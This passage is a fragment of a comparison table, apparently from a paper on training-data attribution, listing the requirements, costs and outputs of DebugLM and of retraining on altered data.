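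| DebugLM | Control over training and a name for each dataset | Training on two versions of every example | The name of a dataset | No | Large language models |
| Retraining on changed data | Control over training | Dozens of training runs | The effect of one chosen change | Yes | Any data, if the runs are affordable |
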